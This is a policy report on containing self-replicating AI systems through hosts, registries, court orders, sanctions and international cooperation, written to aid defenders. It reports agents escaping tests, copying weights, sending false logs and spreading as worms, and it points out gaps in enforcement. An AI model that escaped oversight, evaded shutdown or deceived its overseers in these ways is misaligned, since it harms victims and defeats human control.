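An AI vendor has the most to gain from stopping its own model. But suppliers can't help until they know about the problem, and the vendor may want to finish its investigation before disclosing it, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time the vendor contacts them.

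### MaxiDed's accounts

Bulletproof hosts rarely publish their finances, but Dutch and Thai police seized the records of one, MaxiDed, in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses MaxiDed's database, which covers more than seven years, and checks it against wiretaps and payment records.

MaxiDed had no network of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers that they rented from ordinary hosting firms, 394 of them in all. Many offers listed the kinds of abuse they allowed. MaxiDed handled the customers and their payments and kept 20% of each merchant's sales. It also sold some servers itself, nearly all for lawful use. Its accounts, in thousands of dollars, were:

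| Period | Revenue | Payments to merchants and hosts | Profit before staff and offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 1,303 | 582 | 721 |
| 2015–2016 | 1,348 | 1,297 | 51 |
| 2017 to May 2018 | 744 | 1,236 | −491 |
| Total | 3,395 | 3,115 | 281 |

A 9% rise in these costs would have wiped out MaxiDed's profit. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that raising such a host's costs may be a good way to put it out of business. However, MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing site, DepFile, which made $4.4 million over the period and never paid MaxiDed for about $399,000 worth of servers. Had it paid, MaxiDed's profit would have been $680,000, and its costs would have had to rise by 22% to wipe that out. The owners also had a reason to keep MaxiDed running at a loss, because it supplied servers to DepFile, which made them more money.

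MaxiDed's customers paid surprisingly little extra for servers that allowed abuse. The median monthly price rose from $25 to $35 for a virtual server and from $95 to $146 for a physical one. At the same 54% markup as the physical servers, the two H100s that run the larger Qwen model would cost about $8–12 an hour instead of $5–8. The markup for GPUs could be much higher, though, because they are scarcer than the servers MaxiDed sold. Criminal demand also seems to have been limited, since customers bought only a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse.

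The ordinary hosts that supplied MaxiDed's servers ended at most 23% of leases early in any category of abuse by shutting down servers. In the riskiest category, which allowed traffic with forged sender addresses, they ended 19%, and the customer lost a median of six days out of a typical 31-day lease. At the median price of $174 a month, the customer lost about $34 per shutdown, or $6 when averaged over all leases in that category. Customers had paid in advance, so MaxiDed lost nothing. In one case it charged the customer a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a server back on.

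Faster shutdowns would have changed this. A customer who paid for a month each time but lost every server after one day would need 31 leases for a month of service, at a cost of about $5,400. A host can make the business unattractive without refusing every criminal customer, but it has to find them early in the lease.

Fifteen of the 394 hosting firms supplied half of the abusive servers that MaxiDed's main merchants sold. Even if those 15 had cooperated, the merchants could have moved to hundreds of others. The firms also had no reason to contact one another, because each saw only a few bad customers and couldn't easily tell that the others had the same problem. When Noroozian and colleagues looked up 220 of the servers in the public address records, none of the entries led to MaxiDed.

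### How suppliers cooperate without an order

Some suppliers choose a trusted notifier, an organisation whose reports they agree to handle first because it has already checked the facts. LegitScript had this role for pharmacy domain names registered through eNom. This saves staff time and lowers the risk of a wrongful suspension. For escaped AI systems, the model's developer is an obvious candidate because it can recognise its own agents. But the developer also has an interest in how the incident looks, so a host should accept its evidence about which account to isolate without relying on its opinion of how serious the incident is.

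Information-sharing groups let suppliers compare what they have seen. They can be temporary, like the Conficker Working Group, or permanent. StopBadware, a non-profit, regularly sent lists of addresses that distributed malware to hosting providers that had asked for them. Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied this arrangement in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*. A group like this reaches the providers that already want to help, and it can do more for them if its members also report when they have acted, which is the information A lacks about B in the two-host example.

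Contracts can make such promises enforceable. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 people from government, industry and elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants expected cloud providers, resellers and API platforms to hold some of the records and the means to fix a problem. They wanted contracts to require incident reporting and the preservation of evidence, and to allow audits of suppliers. A customer usually has the most influence over such terms before it signs, but a large cloud firm is unlikely to rewrite its contract for a small customer. Government departments and big companies could get the clauses into standard contracts, which would also benefit smaller customers.

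Networks can also put pressure on one another, since most are free to choose whom they connect to. After two carriers dropped McColo, others had reason to worry about their own reputations. Such pressure works best against a host with its own network and few connections. A carrier that wanted to punish MaxiDed would have had to disconnect hundreds of ordinary firms and their innocent customers. Intel 471 also lists relationships with upstream networks among the protections of today's bulletproof hosts, and it describes a market that is more fragmented than when a few hosts dominated it.

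### Do abuse notices work?

Nearly all of this cooperation starts with a report that the recipient is free to ignore. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* distinguishes the incentives of three groups: those who collect evidence, the intermediaries who receive it, and the owners of the affected machines. A report can fail at any of these points, for example if a host forwards it to a customer who never reads it.

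Detailed notices do help, as does contacting a site's operator directly. In the autumn of 2011, Vasek and Moore sent reports about websites that were distributing malware for *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*. Detailed notices worked immediately, with a clean-up rate of 32%. Among 760,935 website hijackings that Google identified between July 2014 and June 2015, reaching the site's operator directly raised the chance of a clean-up by more than half and shortened infections by at least 62%.

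A report's contents seem to matter more than its sender. In a randomised experiment with websites infected by the Asprox botnet, researchers sent notices as either a private individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports increased clean-up, but a better-known sender made no measurable difference. This suggests that if a small company finds a replicator on its servers, a host may take its evidence as seriously as a famous firm's.

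These results mostly concern owners of hijacked websites, who wanted the malware gone and needed to know where it was. A host that rents eight GPUs to a replicator, by contrast, would lose income by acting on a notice. Details should still help by lowering the risk of a mistake, but hosts will probably act against paying customers less often than these clean-up rates suggest. If there is evidence that the customer's payments may be fraudulent, a good notice would include it, since that removes the host's main reason to wait.

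### The US agencies' guide

In October 2026, three US agencies published advice for developers whose agents misbehave. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, so the guide isn't limited to systems smarter than people.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten:

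| Practice | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit what agents can reach and build ways to stop them quickly |
| 2. Readiness of staff | Define severity levels, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the harness, the machine and the network |
| 4. Secure monitors | Test the monitors and keep agents away from them |
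| 5. Evidence | Keep weights and logs, and have people verify the key facts |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from clean versions and test the controls before restarting |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Make the reports the law requires, then share more with NIST and the NSA |
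| 10. Public | Publish information where appropriate |

Under the first practice, which deals directly with replication, developers should pay particular attention to any channel that an agent could use to copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. The sixth practice includes looking for similar agents with the same problem, which could shorten delays like those seen in July.

The agencies wrote the guide mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say it may also apply to those that deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA especially had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the guide the federal government's most detailed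 cybersecurity guidance for securing test environments.

The guide gives hosts, registrars and other outside suppliers a much smaller role. It says developers should tell any supplier whose systems an agent has compromised, and should share lessons with infrastructure providers afterwards. But it doesn't advise a host that receives such a warning on how fast to isolate a machine or what evidence to demand. The co-founder of Mitiga points out in TechRadar that the guide tells developers to revoke only credentials under their own control. If an agent has stolen a key from another vendor, that vendor or its customer has to revoke it.

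The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap because it covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. If a criminal deliberately starts a replicator, its copying isn't what the agencies call a control incident, although a host would have to take the same steps to stop it. The distinction is useful mainly to a developer trying to learn why its agent disobeyed.

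The guide does not commit cloud firms, registries or AI developers to a joint response, and they did not have to sign it. NIST plans a community of interest for government, industry and researchers, which could at least get the suppliers to practise together. A commitment that changed providers' incentives would have to specify its members, the evidence that triggers action, a deadline (such as one hour to isolate a machine) and who compensates a customer suspended by mistake.

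### Arguments for and against relying on goodwill

Voluntary action can be very fast because a host can disconnect a machine under its own terms of service, without first applying to a court. Its staff also know what is normal for their customers. They may recognise that forty servers restarting at night belong to a backup company, which a judge or police officer would have to find out. But a host knows only its own part of the system, and what it knows does little to help others if it keeps quiet to protect its revenue.

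Private companies can also act across borders more easily than police can. A cloud firm can suspend an account and all its machines in a dozen countries under one contract, and the registries that helped against Conficker were spread over about a hundred countries. But voluntary cooperation fails when a company would rather keep the customer, and a bulletproof host can choose a location where it is easier to refuse. Defenders then need carriers willing to disconnect the host or authorities with the power to compel it.

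The lack of any duty is therefore a serious weakness, though some obligations may still develop from voluntary rules. National Law Review's lawyers expect the US guide to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could matter when a victim sues. This gives developers more reason to act promptly, but it has much less effect on hosts and registrars because the guide barely addresses them.

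Effort also varies widely between hosts. In an older count by Roman Hussy of abuse.ch, a service that tracks malware, hosts took an average of just over three days to remove sites that distributed it. The slowest took nearly 20 days, according to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*. Publishing each host's average removal time would be worthwhile because customers and carriers could then put pressure on the worst hosts. It would also help a replicator pick the slow ones, but a capable system can measure the delays itself.

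Critics can also object that companies would exercise a great deal of power without a judge or an appeal. If a cloud firm wrongly accuses a lawful start-up and shares the accusation with model vendors and payment companies, the start-up could lose its servers, its models and its income in one afternoon. This objection gets stronger as cooperation improves, because false accusations would spread faster.

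The best answer is to make the first step easy to undo. A host can reconnect an isolated machine within minutes if the customer has a good explanation. NiceNIC restored hundreds of paused domain names in a month, so reversals are practical even in bulk. Whoever shared the accusation should send the correction to the same companies just as quickly. As with a paused API account, the host should hear from a person before it reconnects the machine.

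## Legal orders and cooperation across borders

A host that might ignore a request in order to keep a paying customer can't safely ignore an order from a court in its own country. A court order also helps a willing host, which can tell an angry customer that it had no choice. But the applicant has to convince a judge first, and the judge's power is mostly limited to that country.

### Orders in the United States

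Microsoft has brought the same type of civil lawsuit against botnets since 2010. It would work equally well against a self-replicating AI system that criminals run:

1. A victim sues in a federal court. The defendants are usually "John Does", people whose names the victim doesn't know. The main legal ground is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue over hacking that cost them at least $5,000.
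2. The victim asks for a temporary restraining order without warning the defendants. It has to swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before they could be heard. It also has to show that it will probably win, and that the order is fair and in the public interest.
3. The judge decides, sometimes within hours. Microsoft sued over the Waledac botnet on February 22, 2010, and got an order against 277 domain names the same day.
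4. The victim serves the order on registries and hosts. Nobody accuses them of anything, but under the All Writs Act a court can direct outsiders whose help it needs.
5. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a hearing follows on a longer injunction. Anyone the order harms can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice.

Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company, so a US judge can order it to seize any .com name, even one that a Russian bought from a Chinese registrar.

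A court that hears only one side can make serious mistakes. In June 2014 a judge in Nevada, having heard only from Microsoft, gave it control of more than twenty domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives home computers a permanent name on the internet. Microsoft meant to block only the names that criminals were using, but No-IP said that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic and that millions of innocent users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

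Prosecutors can separately ask a judge to let agents seize a domain or server. The judge must find probable cause, based on an FBI agent's sworn statement, that it is property used in a crime. The owner can contest the seizure afterwards. The government can also require a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, which gives investigators time to apply for a warrant or court order to obtain them.

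### The UK's suspension orders

In 2026 the UK created a court order specifically for this purpose. Under the Crime and Policing Act, a judge can order a registry or registrar to block a domain name, or an "IP address provider" to block an IP address, for up to 12 months at a time. An IP address provider is a company that receives IP addresses from someone else and passes them on, so the term should cover many hosting companies. Police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority and two regulators can apply for an order.

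The orders became available to officers of one of these regulators, the Gambling Commission, on November 30 (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect*). Nominet, which runs .uk, says in *UK Crime and Policing Act* that the Home Office had expected the legislation bringing the powers into effect by the end of that month. Police therefore probably got the powers at about the same time.

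The judge needs reasonable grounds to believe four things:

- Somebody is using the address or name for serious crime, such as an offence that would normally bring a first offender at least three years in prison, or one that yields a large profit.
- The case has a link to the UK, for example a British victim or a device in the country.
- Blocking is necessary and proportionate.
- The company won't block the address or name without an order, or a block without one would seriously harm the effort against the crime.

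Police can get an order to block a domain name based only on its future criminal use, but they cannot do this for an IP address. If a replicator generated its domain names by a formula, as the Conficker worm did, police could have the names blocked before it used them, but they would have to list every name in the order.

*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* sets out the procedure. The court normally gives the company at least two business days to respond, so if police serve notice on a Friday, the hearing is on Tuesday at the earliest. At one new copy per copy per day, a system would grow about 55-fold in those four days. But the judge can decide without notice if waiting would defeat the purpose, and can accept a spoken application or hold the hearing by video. In an emergency, the delay would depend mainly on how soon a senior officer approves the application and finds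 a judge.

Secrecy may be a bigger problem for a coordinated cut-off. A company that receives notice of an application mustn't tell anyone about it without permission from a judge or an officer, and the order can extend this duty. Nominet points out that a registry and a registrar then can't alert each other. A notified company also couldn't warn the replicator's other hosts or its model vendor. Police should therefore list these companies in advance and give written permission to contact them.

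Disobeying an order is contempt of court. Anyone affected by an order, possibly including a front company through which the system rents its servers, can ask the judge to change or cancel it. Orders can name foreign companies, and police can serve the orders electronically. A registrar in Asia with no business in Britain faces little risk of punishment if it ignores an order, though it may still comply. Some of the registries that hesitated over Conficker said they wanted a court order, and the British government's reason for the new powers is that foreign companies don't always act on informal requests.

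For .uk names, the government still wants police to try voluntary suspension first. Nominet normally gives the owner 48 hours' notice, according to the industry news site Domain Incite, but can skip the notice if the risk is imminent.

### Orders in the European Union

The EU has no single shutdown order. Each member state's law determines who can order a shutdown, and the Digital Services Act sets out what orders against illegal content should contain: the legal basis, the reasons, enough detail to find the material, and how to appeal. The host must report back what it did and when. In the Netherlands, a prosecutor with an investigating judge's approval can order a provider to immediately make data inaccessible to end a crime or prevent new ones. This power suits a replicator's files, but a Dutch prosecutor who finds another copy in France still needs French help.

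### When no human controls the system

All of these procedures assume that a person or company has done something wrong. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be a defendant. This doesn't matter if a criminal started the system, because a court can treat that person as a John Doe. If the system escaped from its developer, the developer is easy to find, but an order to stop the copies is pointless once the developer has lost control of them. The applicant instead needs an order against the hosts, based on some offence or civil wrong.

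The UK's definition of crime covers conduct that constitutes a criminal offence, and hacking is an offence only if a person does it knowingly. A lawyer could argue that copies which break into a hospital's computers without anybody's knowledge commit no crime. Seizing property in the United States raises the same problem, because the government can bring a case against a server or a domain name without naming a defendant but still has to prove an underlying crime.

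A judge might reject the argument, particularly if somebody knew what the copies were doing and let them continue, or opened an account for them. Applicants must raise the issue themselves, because the British rules require them to disclose everything material to the decision. Parliament could remove the doubt by letting a judge act when a program gains access to computers without permission, whether or not a person directs it.

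The missing defendant matters mainly when a host refuses, because a willing host can act under its own terms of service.

### Lumma Stealer and Emotet

Lumma Stealer was malware that criminals rented to steal passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets. On May 13, 2025, Microsoft filed a civil case in Georgia, and the court's order let the company seize or block about 2,300 domains, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. The malware had infected 394,000 Windows computers in the two months ending May 16. GeekWire's *Microsoft leads crackdown on Lumma Stealer malware with DOJ, Europol and others* lists the US Justice Department, Europol, a Japanese cybercrime centre and Cloudflare among Microsoft's partners.

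The civil order cut infected computers off from the servers that collected their data. Meanwhile, the Justice Department took over the central command structure, as Hickman reports in *Microsoft’s Digital Crimes Unit takes global action against Lumma malware*. It had warrants for five domains where Lumma's customers logged in. Agents seized two on May 19, Lumma's operators announced three replacements the next day, and agents seized those on May 21. Legal procedures rarely keep up this well, and here it helped that the replacement domains were under American control and the prosecutors were already before a judge.

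The operators remained free. According to the security company Check Point, Lumma's developer told customers that police had wiped the main server remotely because they couldn't seize it where it was. Trend Micro, another security company, saw the number of targeted accounts return to its usual level between June and July. Lumma had also moved much of its infrastructure to a Russian host.

Emotet, a botnet that sold other criminals access to infected computers, took longer to return. In January 2021, police from eight countries (the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, the UK, the US and Canada) took control of several hundred servers. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. The police then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a file set to remove the malware on April 25.

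| | Emotet | Lumma Stealer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | Police and prosecutors in eight countries | A US civil order, US seizure warrants and police in Europe and Japan |
| Infected computers | More than 1.6 million in under ten months | 394,000 in two months |
| What defenders took | Several hundred servers | About 2,300 domains and the central command structure |
| Time to recovery | New infections after about nine and a half months | Usual activity within about two months |

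Emotet returned within a year of the police operation. In mid-November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot, another gang's malware, began to download a new version of it. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. This was far fewer than before the police operation, so the operation did lasting damage.

Two cases are too few to show that seizing servers works better than seizing domains. The police who took down Emotet also removed the malware from victims' computers, so its operators had to start again by infecting new ones. In both cases, someone still had the software and a way to distribute it. An agent-file replicator could return even more easily, since anyone who kept its few small files could restart it with a new server and key.

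### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to a data centre that refuses to switch off a machine. If companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, and cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop."

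They put it last in a series of responses:

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection and revoked credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' machines |
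| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| Forced network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges and data centres | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computers abroad |

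A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify. In the paper's example, a firm adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates extra logins under the firm's billing account, and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the firm's version.

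Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. For example, officials may struggle to find where the agent physically runs, and on-site backup power can keep a data centre running after it loses its grid connection, as happened in two recent cases. Officials would also face legal and institutional uncertainties, such as who may give the order and who has to carry it out. Current policy proposals do little to address these problems because they concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

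Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) stresses that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while the authorities wait for a court to act. The white paper concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that moves faster than officials can find it and issue an order. It also does not cover a true catastrophe, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

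Since 2025, Texas has required new large electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply during a power shortage. The state could extend this requirement to other emergencies, such as the spread of a self-replicating AI system, but backup generators would still start and keep the data centres running.

A stronger objection is that cutting the power is far too blunt for most replicators. Two H100s use about 1.4 kW, not counting the rest of the server. That is less than 0.003% of the power in a 50 MW data centre, and most of the remainder serves other customers, possibly including the hospitals the authorities want to protect. Ordering the data centre's operator to unplug one server would have the same effect on the replicator.

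### What AI laws add

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers of the most capable models report within five days if a model has copied its own weights out of their control. These reports are useful, but they come too late to help a host stop the first copies.

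The Act barely applies to hosts that only rent out machines, and it doesn't apply to registries. If the Commission withdrew an open-weight model, its developer would have to stop offering it but couldn't recall copies that others had downloaded. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether that exemption covers an agent that breaks out of an internal test and onto the internet, as OpenAI's did in July.

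In the US, Congress is considering three main proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
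- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could help hosts indirectly, because a developer that has to pay for the damage has a good reason to compensate a host for shutting down a customer. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

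A separate bipartisan bill from July would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* notes that a model might copy itself across the internet to avoid being shut down.

| Legal instrument | Hosts and compute suppliers | Registries and registrars | API vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
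| UK suspension order | Only to block an IP address | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | No, if they only rent out machines | No | Only for models they developed |
| The US bills | No | No | Only for models they developed |

The older court powers are therefore more useful than the new AI laws for cutting off a system. But while the British order can isolate a weight-based copy, it can't make a compute supplier switch off the GPUs or preserve the disk.

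### Asking another country for help

When a machine is abroad, police traditionally ask for mutual legal assistance. They send a request to their own justice ministry, which passes it to its counterpart in the other country. A prosecutor there checks it and may need a court to order the host to act. The answer comes back the same way. In 2014 a committee of the Council of Europe found that requests normally took six to 24 months, and the European Commission gives an average of ten months. The other country can also refuse, for instance because helping would harm its security or because the conduct isn't a crime there, which might be the case if no human controls the system.

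Several agreements offer something faster, but mostly for obtaining evidence:

| Agreement | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | Contact points open day and night, and quick preservation of data for at least 60 days | Russia and China haven't joined |
| Its second protocol (2022) | Direct requests to foreign registrars and providers for customers' details, and faster help in emergencies | It applies only between countries that have ratified it |
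| EU e-Evidence rules (2023) | Direct orders to providers in other EU countries, with ten days to answer or eight hours in an emergency | They produce data and can't shut anything down |
| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Contact points and sharing of electronic evidence, potentially worldwide | It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and states can still refuse |

The e-Evidence rules have applied since August 18, 2026. They cover hosts, registries and registrars that offer services in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, which have to name a representative in the EU to receive orders. In an emergency, a French prosecutor could use the rules to learn within eight hours who pays for a server in Ireland. The rules define an emergency as an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure. A replicator that has so far only rented servers and stolen passwords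 might not qualify, in which case the company would have ten days to respond.

Even when legal orders can only obtain evidence, they can help police cut off the system. Once police know the customer's other accounts, they can ask each supplier to suspend them voluntarily. Preserving logs early keeps them from disappearing before a formal request arrives.

The UN convention could bring in countries that reject the Budapest Convention, but human rights groups and technology companies oppose it because they fear governments will use it to get data on dissidents. Such use would also make companies slower to trust requests. Requests only to isolate a machine, without handing over anyone's data, would avoid much of this problem.

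### Sanctions on hosts

A government that can't order a foreign host to act can forbid its own companies to do business with that host. In February 2025 the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host. The US sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July. Sanctions can cut a host off from banks, carriers and Western data centres, and unlike a court order, they don't require proof that a particular customer committed an offence.

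Sanctions are easy to evade if the host can change its name. According to the US Treasury, Aeza moved part of its infrastructure to a British front company, Hypercore, which the US sanctioned in November 2025. The EU sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, in May 2025, but news of the plans had leaked, and the owners began moving the business to the.hosting before the sanctions took effect. Dutch investigators seized the.hosting's servers a year later.

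A sanctioned host also keeps its IP addresses. RIPE NCC, which allocates addresses in Europe, only stops the company from transferring them, which keeps them from a successor if the company hasn't already handed them over. Sanctions are far too slow to stop a particular copy of a replicator, but they could make the host more expensive and less reliable for the next one.

### A copy in a country that declines to help

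Suppose a weight-based replicator breaks into companies in Germany. One of its copies runs on two rented H100s in a country that doesn't answer German requests. It uses a .com name to contact the others and pays its host in a stablecoin. A Swedish carrier connects the host to the rest of the internet. The case might develop like this:

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | German police ask the host and the country's police to isolate the machine and save its contents | No answer |
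| Day 1 | A US court orders Verisign to redirect the .com name to a sinkhole | The copy keeps running but loses contact, and the sinkhole reveals copies in other countries |
| Day 2 | The stablecoin's issuer freezes the wallet | The copy can't renew its rental but runs until its prepaid credit is used up |
| Day 10 | The Swedish carrier blocks the machine's address | The copy can't use that route to reach new victims |
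| Month 3 | The EU sanctions the host | Other carriers and suppliers leave it |
| Month 10 | The country formally refuses legal assistance | Nothing changes |

The dates are illustrative, but the sequence is realistic. The useful steps all happen outside the country and don't need its consent. They can still fail if the host has a second carrier inside the country or if somebody else pays the rent.

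In the earlier model with 90% participation, where each copy tries to start another every ten days, the population shrinks if copies at non-participating providers last less than 82 days on average. If investigators do nothing but wait ten months for legal assistance, $R$ is about 3.2 and the population grows. If they can isolate those copies after ten days, $R$ is 0.28. They should still send the formal request, because it may eventually lead to evidence or an arrest, but they shouldn't delay the other steps for it.

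### What governments want

A state may refuse to help because it distrusts whoever is asking, even if it doesn't want the system to survive. The United States, the EU, China and Russia would all be harmed by a replicator that attacked their own networks, but their other interests differ.

The US wants to protect its companies' lead. Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports that President Trump, asked about the July incident, said he was looking at controls but didn't want to restrict AI firms and "come in second to China". More than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI firms had just asked the government to support international efforts to develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI. The US also needs treaties less than other countries do, because so many registries, cloud firms and model vendors are American. It didn't sign the UN convention when the treaty opened for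 signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

Many of the companies the EU would need to reach are foreign, but its e-Evidence rules and the AI Act both apply to companies outside Europe that serve European customers. The EU also signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi, as did China and Russia.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. But Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without the government's approval. A Chinese host could therefore suspend a customer at an American company's request, but could break the law by sending that company the disk image. Foreign investigators should request the suspension and the disk image separately.

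Russia objects to the Budapest Convention on grounds of sovereignty, because one article lets police obtain data in another country with the consent of whoever may lawfully disclose it, without asking that country's government. It proposed the UN convention as an alternative. Russia acts selectively against cybercrime. In January 2022, after an American request, its security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from Western companies. Cooperation collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In April 2025 Russian police arrested Aeza's founders in a case involving a drug market with customers in Russia. Many Russian criminal groups avoid arrest by not attacking Russian victims. An AI system that attacked Russians along with everyone else would not have that protection, so Russia would have a better reason to help against it than against an ordinary botnet.

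A state that helps by seizing a server with the weights of an unreleased American model obtains a model it might otherwise have spent years trying to match. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that one government may be unable to prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has. The US might therefore hesitate to tell China or Russia where such a copy is running. This concern doesn't apply to open-weight models like Qwen, whose weights are already public.

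Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to let others track their chips. But a model that took 10,000 GPUs or more to train can run on a few, so even a small country could shelter many copies. Threatening that country over two GPUs would be hard to justify while a carrier or a stablecoin issuer can still act. Governments could agree in advance on a narrower promise, in which each commits only to isolating a reported machine within hours, and negotiate later over the disk, the evidence and any prosecution.

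## Systems that run on hijacked devices

A hosting provider can isolate a reported machine within minutes if the machine is in its own data centre. But a replicator that breaks into computers and runs its own model on them may be in thousands of homes and offices. It has no hosting account to suspend or API key to revoke, and its victims pay for the electricity and internet connection.

The victims have suppliers of their own, though, and several of these can interfere:

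| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the infected network | Disconnect or reset the machine | They have to notice the infection first |
| The victim's internet provider | Warn the customer, restrict the connection or block known control servers | It often can't tell which device in a household is infected |
| Carriers | Drop traffic to control servers | They see only what crosses their own networks |
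| Device makers and update services | Close the security hole, and sometimes remove the malware | Many cheap or old devices get no updates |
| File hosts | Stop supplying model weights | Other sites have duplicates, and infected machines can pass the files on |

An internet provider usually knows its customer better than a host that has rented GPUs to a front company, because it has the customer's real name, street address and phone number. But a customer whose television has been hijacked has done nothing wrong and probably doesn't know it is infected.

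Updates can reach far more machines than phone calls can, as long as someone still issues them. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted a Chinese hacking group's malware from hundreds of American routers. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The FBI's protection against reinfection lasted only until the owner next restarted the router. The UK has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected devices, which prevents some of these problems in new products but doesn't protect devices people already own.

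The developer of an open-weight model can do very little after releasing it. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to stop such a model from acting as a worm.

### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a worm that needs no commercial model. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed its own open-weight model. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent queries to an infected GPU machine.

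The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. The network contained Linux servers, Windows computers and internet of things (IoT) devices, which are everyday equipment with a network connection. On average, the worm found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. A company that took the median ten days to detect an intruder would not have known about the worm by the end of the run.

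The researchers planted common vulnerabilities on the machines, so a well-maintained network would be harder for the worm to spread through. They also left out features that would help the worm hide, so the runs don't show how quickly a company would notice a criminal's version.

Removing any single machine would not have stopped the worm, but the machines that ran its model mattered more than the others. Suppose three infected servers run the model and twenty other machines send them prompts. The other twenty can no longer use it to plan attacks once the company isolates all three servers, but if the company misses one, that server may be able to run the model for all of them.

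The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended, by reading the public advisories while it ran. This leaves device makers and their customers much less time to patch. Conficker appeared four weeks after the fix was released, but an AI worm might need only days.

### A model on fifteen TV boxes

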